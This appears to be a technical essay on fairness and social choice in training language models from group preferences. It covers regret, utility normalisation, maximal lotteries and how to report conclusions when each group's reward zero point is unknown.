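According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, designers have to specify a fallback for each agent but usually leave it implicit. In language model training, the natural candidate is the reference model. Chakraborty and colleagues used the original model as a baseline to evaluate their policies, but not to decide which group was worst off. A KL penalty alone doesn't make the reference model a fairness baseline, because it limits how far the policy moves from that model but doesn't measure what each group gains.

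*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) compares groups by their training loss. The loss depends on the policy's implied reward for the chosen response minus its implied reward for the rejected one, both measured relative to the reference model. Offsets cancel in this difference, but the loss still depends on how predictable a group's choices are. In the running example, B's members agree less with one another than A's do, so even a policy that predicted every choice probability exactly would have an average loss of 0.38 for A and 0.50 for B, and B would look worse served.

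The baseline can also move during training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes Nash-MTL, a method that in effect treats each update to the model as a bargaining problem. It weights each objective by roughly 1 divided by how much the combined update improves it. Adding a constant to an objective doesn't change the update, which depends only on how the objectives change. The final policy still depends on the original model, since each update starts where the last one ended. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) instead finds a competitive equilibrium between several training objectives and maximises the product of their improvements over it.

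If representatives of A and B failed to agree, a company would be unlikely to release the raw pretrained model. It might keep its previous chatbot, train on pooled preferences or release nothing. This weakens the argument for using the pretrained model, which is that it represents what people would have without preference training. The model's behaviour also reflects who wrote its training text and how the developer selected that text, and neither gives a group a claim to a better deal.

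*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) gives evidence that groups start from different places. It trained four base models to answer questions as members of particular groups would, and measured how often a model's top answer matched the group's most common one. Every group improved, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on all five dimensions tested, including politics and gender. Democrats started ahead and gained more, which roughly doubled the political gap. Men started ahead of women, but women gained about three times as much and overtook them.

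A developer who looked only at gains would count women's larger gain as an inequality in their favour, although part of it made up for a worse start. The researchers could see the initial gap because a match rate is a percentage with a real zero. They could not have seen it with separately learned rewards.

### Regret from each group's best option

Regret measures how far a response falls short of the group's favourite available response. It is zero when the group gets that favourite.

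| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's regret | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B's regret | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Larger of the two | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Minimising the larger of the two groups' regrets leaves y2 and y3 tied at 2. A policy that can randomise does better by producing y3 43% of the time and y2 otherwise, which gives both groups an expected regret of 1.14. The comparison still requires both groups' rewards to be in the same unit. Doubling B's rewards doubles its regrets, and y2 becomes the better choice because its larger regret is 2, while y3's is 4.

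A fourth response can break the tie even if nobody would deploy it. Suppose it is worth −1 to A and 2.5 to B. B's best available reward is now higher, so B's regret under y3 rises to 2.5 and y2 wins. If the fourth response is instead worth 3.5 to A and −1 to B, A's regret under y2 rises to 2.5 and y3 wins. The larger of the two groups' regrets under the fourth response is 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, so it is not chosen in either case, but it changes the choice among the others. Adding a response that both groups dislike would have no effect.

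This dependence also limits what a developer can reuse. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a guarantee of low regret for one set of policies generally doesn't carry over to another. It therefore presents a method meant to learn each stakeholder's utilities accurately enough to reuse them when the available policies change.

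A group can also have zero regret and still be badly served. If y1 is dangerous for B's members and the other two responses are worse, B's regret under y1 is zero. And a group's favourite response is not necessarily every member's favourite. Brodkey and colleagues measure the resulting loss as the average value of each member's own best response minus the value of the single best policy for the group. Their guarantees are stronger when this loss is small, so dividing people into groups with similar preferences helps.

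### Equal ranges and equal say

Range scaling, the first step of relative utilitarianism, sets each group's worst response to 0 and its best to 1, which removes both the offset and the unit. A's values for the three responses become 0, 0.33 and 1, and B's become 1, 0.75 and 0. After scaling, y2 has both the highest minimum and the highest sum, although y3 has the highest sum under the original rewards.

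The sum changes because scaling sets how much a unit of A's reward counts relative to a unit of B's. One unit of A's original reward now counts for two thirds as much as one unit of B's. The sum is highest for y2 when this ratio is between a half and three quarters, for y1 when it is lower, and for y3 when it is higher.

The exchange rate depends on which responses are on the list. Adding the fourth response that changed relative utilitarianism's choice earlier, worth −1 to A and −10 to B, makes y3 win on the minimum as well as on the sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider leaving out options that are worse for everyone than some alternative when measuring the spread. That excludes the fourth response, but not one worth 3.1 to A and −10 to B, which also makes y3 win. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states the general result that no method of normalising utilities can respect unanimous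 preferences, avoid dictatorship and ignore irrelevant options.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for equalising variance instead of range. They write mainly about moral uncertainty, but note that comparing theories and comparing people are formally the same problem. Their aim is "equal say", meaning that parties with equal weight should have equal influence over decisions.

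One objection to range scaling uses the example of Sophie, who has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Equalising the ranges makes one lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony, so Sophie must not lie even to save her family from a murderer. Similarly, range scaling would give more influence to a group that sorts all responses into acceptable and unacceptable than to one whose preferences are mostly moderate with a few extremes.

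One of their arguments for variance is geometric. A party's values for n options form a point in n-dimensional space. A party that is indifferent between all the options has no influence, and its point lies on the line where all values are equal. If a party's influence is its distance from that line, equal say means equal distance. Ordinary distance from the line is the standard deviation of the party's values multiplied by a constant, so equal say requires equal variance. They also give a second argument, because other definitions of distance lead to other methods, including range scaling. They prove that only variance normalisation equalises how much each party expects to gain, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in its weight.

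When each party's scores are scaled to have an average of zero and equal variance, the totals for y1, y2 and y3 are −0.09, 0.12 and −0.04, so y2 wins again. This result also depends on which responses are listed, and including the response worth −1 to A and −10 to B changes the choice to y3. The paper therefore recommends normalising once across all the decisions a person might face. Normalising each decision separately treats every decision as equally important to every party. It can also produce cycles, in which the method recommends the first option over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first.

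For a language model, each prompt is a decision. GRPO standardises rewards within each prompt, so it normalises each decision separately. If A's members care a lot about medical answers and very little about legal ones, standardising A's rewards for each prompt gives them as much say on law as on medicine. To follow the paper's recommendation, a developer would average the variance of A's rewards over all prompts and use that average to rescale all of A's rewards by the same factor.

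Equal say concerns influence, which may not match how much anyone benefits. The authors disagree about whether it bears on how theories really compare, though they think it could still be a fair way to reach a decision. Equal say also doesn't establish levels, because setting each group's average to zero is centring.

### Rules that use only pairwise choices

A developer can avoid rewards entirely. Zhong and colleagues propose a second algorithm for preferences that no set of scores can represent. For each pair of responses, it subtracts the share of each group that prefers the second from the share that prefers the first, then averages these margins over the groups. It then looks for a von Neumann winner, which is a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average. Halpern and colleagues call this a maximal lottery.

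The rule uses a lottery because majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. If most people prefer y1 to y2, most prefer y2 to y3 and most prefer y3 to y1, every response loses to another one. When one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the running example, y3 wins 54% of the pooled choices against y1 and 53% against y2, so the rule always picks y3, B's least favourite.

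Zhong and colleagues note that when two equally weighted groups, A and B, fit the Bradley–Terry model, the response that wins a majority of their combined choices also has the highest total reward. A change that A prefers and B opposes wins a majority when A's probability of preferring it exceeds B's probability of opposing it, which happens exactly when A's gain is larger than B's loss. With three groups, majority choice and total reward can favor different responses. A change worth 1 to each of two groups and −3 to a third lowers the total by 1 but wins 50.3% of the choices, because the logistic curve flattens as the loss grows.

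The algorithm lowers each margin more when less data supports it, so the policy relies less on poorly tested responses. With high probability, no other policy beats the resulting policy by more than a bound that halves when the data quadruple. If every group's preferences are transitive, the policy also rarely produces a response that some alternative matches or beats in every group. Halving the bound on how often it does so takes sixteen times as much data.

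Halpern and colleagues also describe a guarantee about total welfare. Distortion is the highest achievable welfare divided by the welfare a rule achieves, in the worst case that fits people's choices. If people choose very consistently, the worst-case distortion of a maximal lottery is about half the lower bound for standard reward learning, and no other rule using one comparison per person can guarantee lower distortion. A maximal lottery works without a zero, but this guarantee needs one because it uses a ratio of welfare levels, and it assumes that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the best policy is worth 0.9 and the chosen one 0.3, the ratio is 3, but adding 1 to everyone's rewards reduces it to about 1.5.

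Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game, not to Nash's bargaining solution. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that adding a constant to the game's payoffs doesn't change its solutions.

None of these rules can measure whether y3 leaves B badly off, because 88% of B's members would prefer y1 whether y3 is useless to them or the worst of three excellent answers. Data with one comparison per person contain even less information. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a 50–50 split could come from a population that is indifferent or from two halves with strong opposing views. They report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal the different types of voter, which allows a developer to optimise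 any welfare function. In the linear models behind that result, each type's reward is a list of weights applied to a response's features. The reward's zero therefore depends on where the features' zero is set, as it does in the first algorithm of Zhong and colleagues.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) extends voting methods to policies by measuring the share of all policies, by volume, that a person ranks below a given one. For one prompt with three responses, the set of all policies is a triangle with a response at each corner. Group A prefers y2 to a third of the triangle, and group B prefers it to three quarters. A policy that produces y2 84% of the time and y3 16% of the time is at the 53rd percentile for both groups, and no other policy has a higher percentile for the group that ranks it lower. Changing the offset or unit of a group's reward doesn't affect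 these percentiles, but they measure only a policy's rank among the alternatives, which could all be bad.

### Predictions that survive an unknown zero

Economists who study when firms enter and leave a market have a similar problem. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), in *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit*, explain that the usual data aren't enough to separate the cost of entering, the fixed cost of operating, and the scrap value a firm receives when it leaves.

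A refundable deposit illustrates why. Suppose money loses 5% of its value to the firm for each year it is delayed. Adding 100 to both the entry cost and the scrap value is like charging a deposit of 100 and returning it when the firm leaves. Tying up that money costs the firm 5 a year, so if its fixed cost also falls by 5 a year, it will make the same decisions as before.

Some predictions are still the same in both versions. A subsidy that reduces the entry cost by 10 has the same effect with or without the deposit, but a 10% subsidy doesn't, because it is worth 10 if the entry cost is 100 and 20 if it is 200. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) develop a general framework for working out which predictions the data determine, including predictions about changes in the available options. They stress that a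 model can have undetermined parts and still determine the answer to a particular question.

The same test works for learned rewards. If the Bradley–Terry model is right and a developer withdraws y2, 88% of B's members will choose y1 over y3, whatever B's offset is. If the developer instead adds the option "none of these", the share who choose it depends on the offset. The data can show whether a new response is one unit better for B than y1, but not whether it is 10% better.

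### Reporting what every plausible offset allows

A developer can apply this to a fairness claim in four steps:

1. Fix what the comparisons determine, which is the reward differences within each group, and state how the groups' units compare.
2. Treat the offset as unknown, and find the values at which each conclusion changes.
3. Use other evidence to limit the offset to a plausible range.
4. Report the conclusions that hold throughout the range, and list the others as undetermined.

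In the running example, let d be the amount to add to B's original rewards to put them on A's scale. With equal units, and one response chosen for certain, the second step gives this table:

| Conclusion | Values of d for which it is true |
|---|---|
| The sum selects y3 | All |
| Maximin selects y1 | Below −1.5 |
| Maximin selects y2 | Between −1.5 and 1 |
| Maximin selects y3 | Above 1 |
| B is worse off than A under y2 | Below −0.5 |
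| B is worse off than A under y3 | Below 3 |

Suppose ratings or refusals suggest that d is between −1 and 2, and the developer can justify treating the two groups' answers as comparable. Then B is worse off than A under y3, even though y3 has the highest total. Maximin also rules out y1. The evidence doesn't determine whether y2 or y3 is better under maximin, or which group is worse off under y2.

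The developer may still have to pick a response. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) deals with a similar case, in which the data give only upper and lower limits for the probability that a treatment helps someone. It chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the values within those limits. Here, regret is how far a response's minimum reward falls below the best minimum available for the same d. Over the range from −1 to 2, the largest regret is 2 for y1, 1 for y2 and 1.5 for y3, so the developer should choose y2. If the range extended to 3, the largest regret for y2 would rise to 2, and the developer should choose y3 instead. Because the choice depends on the range, the developer should publish both.

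With many prompts, d is the average difference between the groups' offsets, so changing the mix of prompts can change d. The Nash product depends on both groups' zeros, so it requires a range for each group's offset. The assumed ratio between the groups' units also needs a range. The sum selects y3 for every value of d, but only if a unit of A's reward is worth more than three quarters of a unit of B's.
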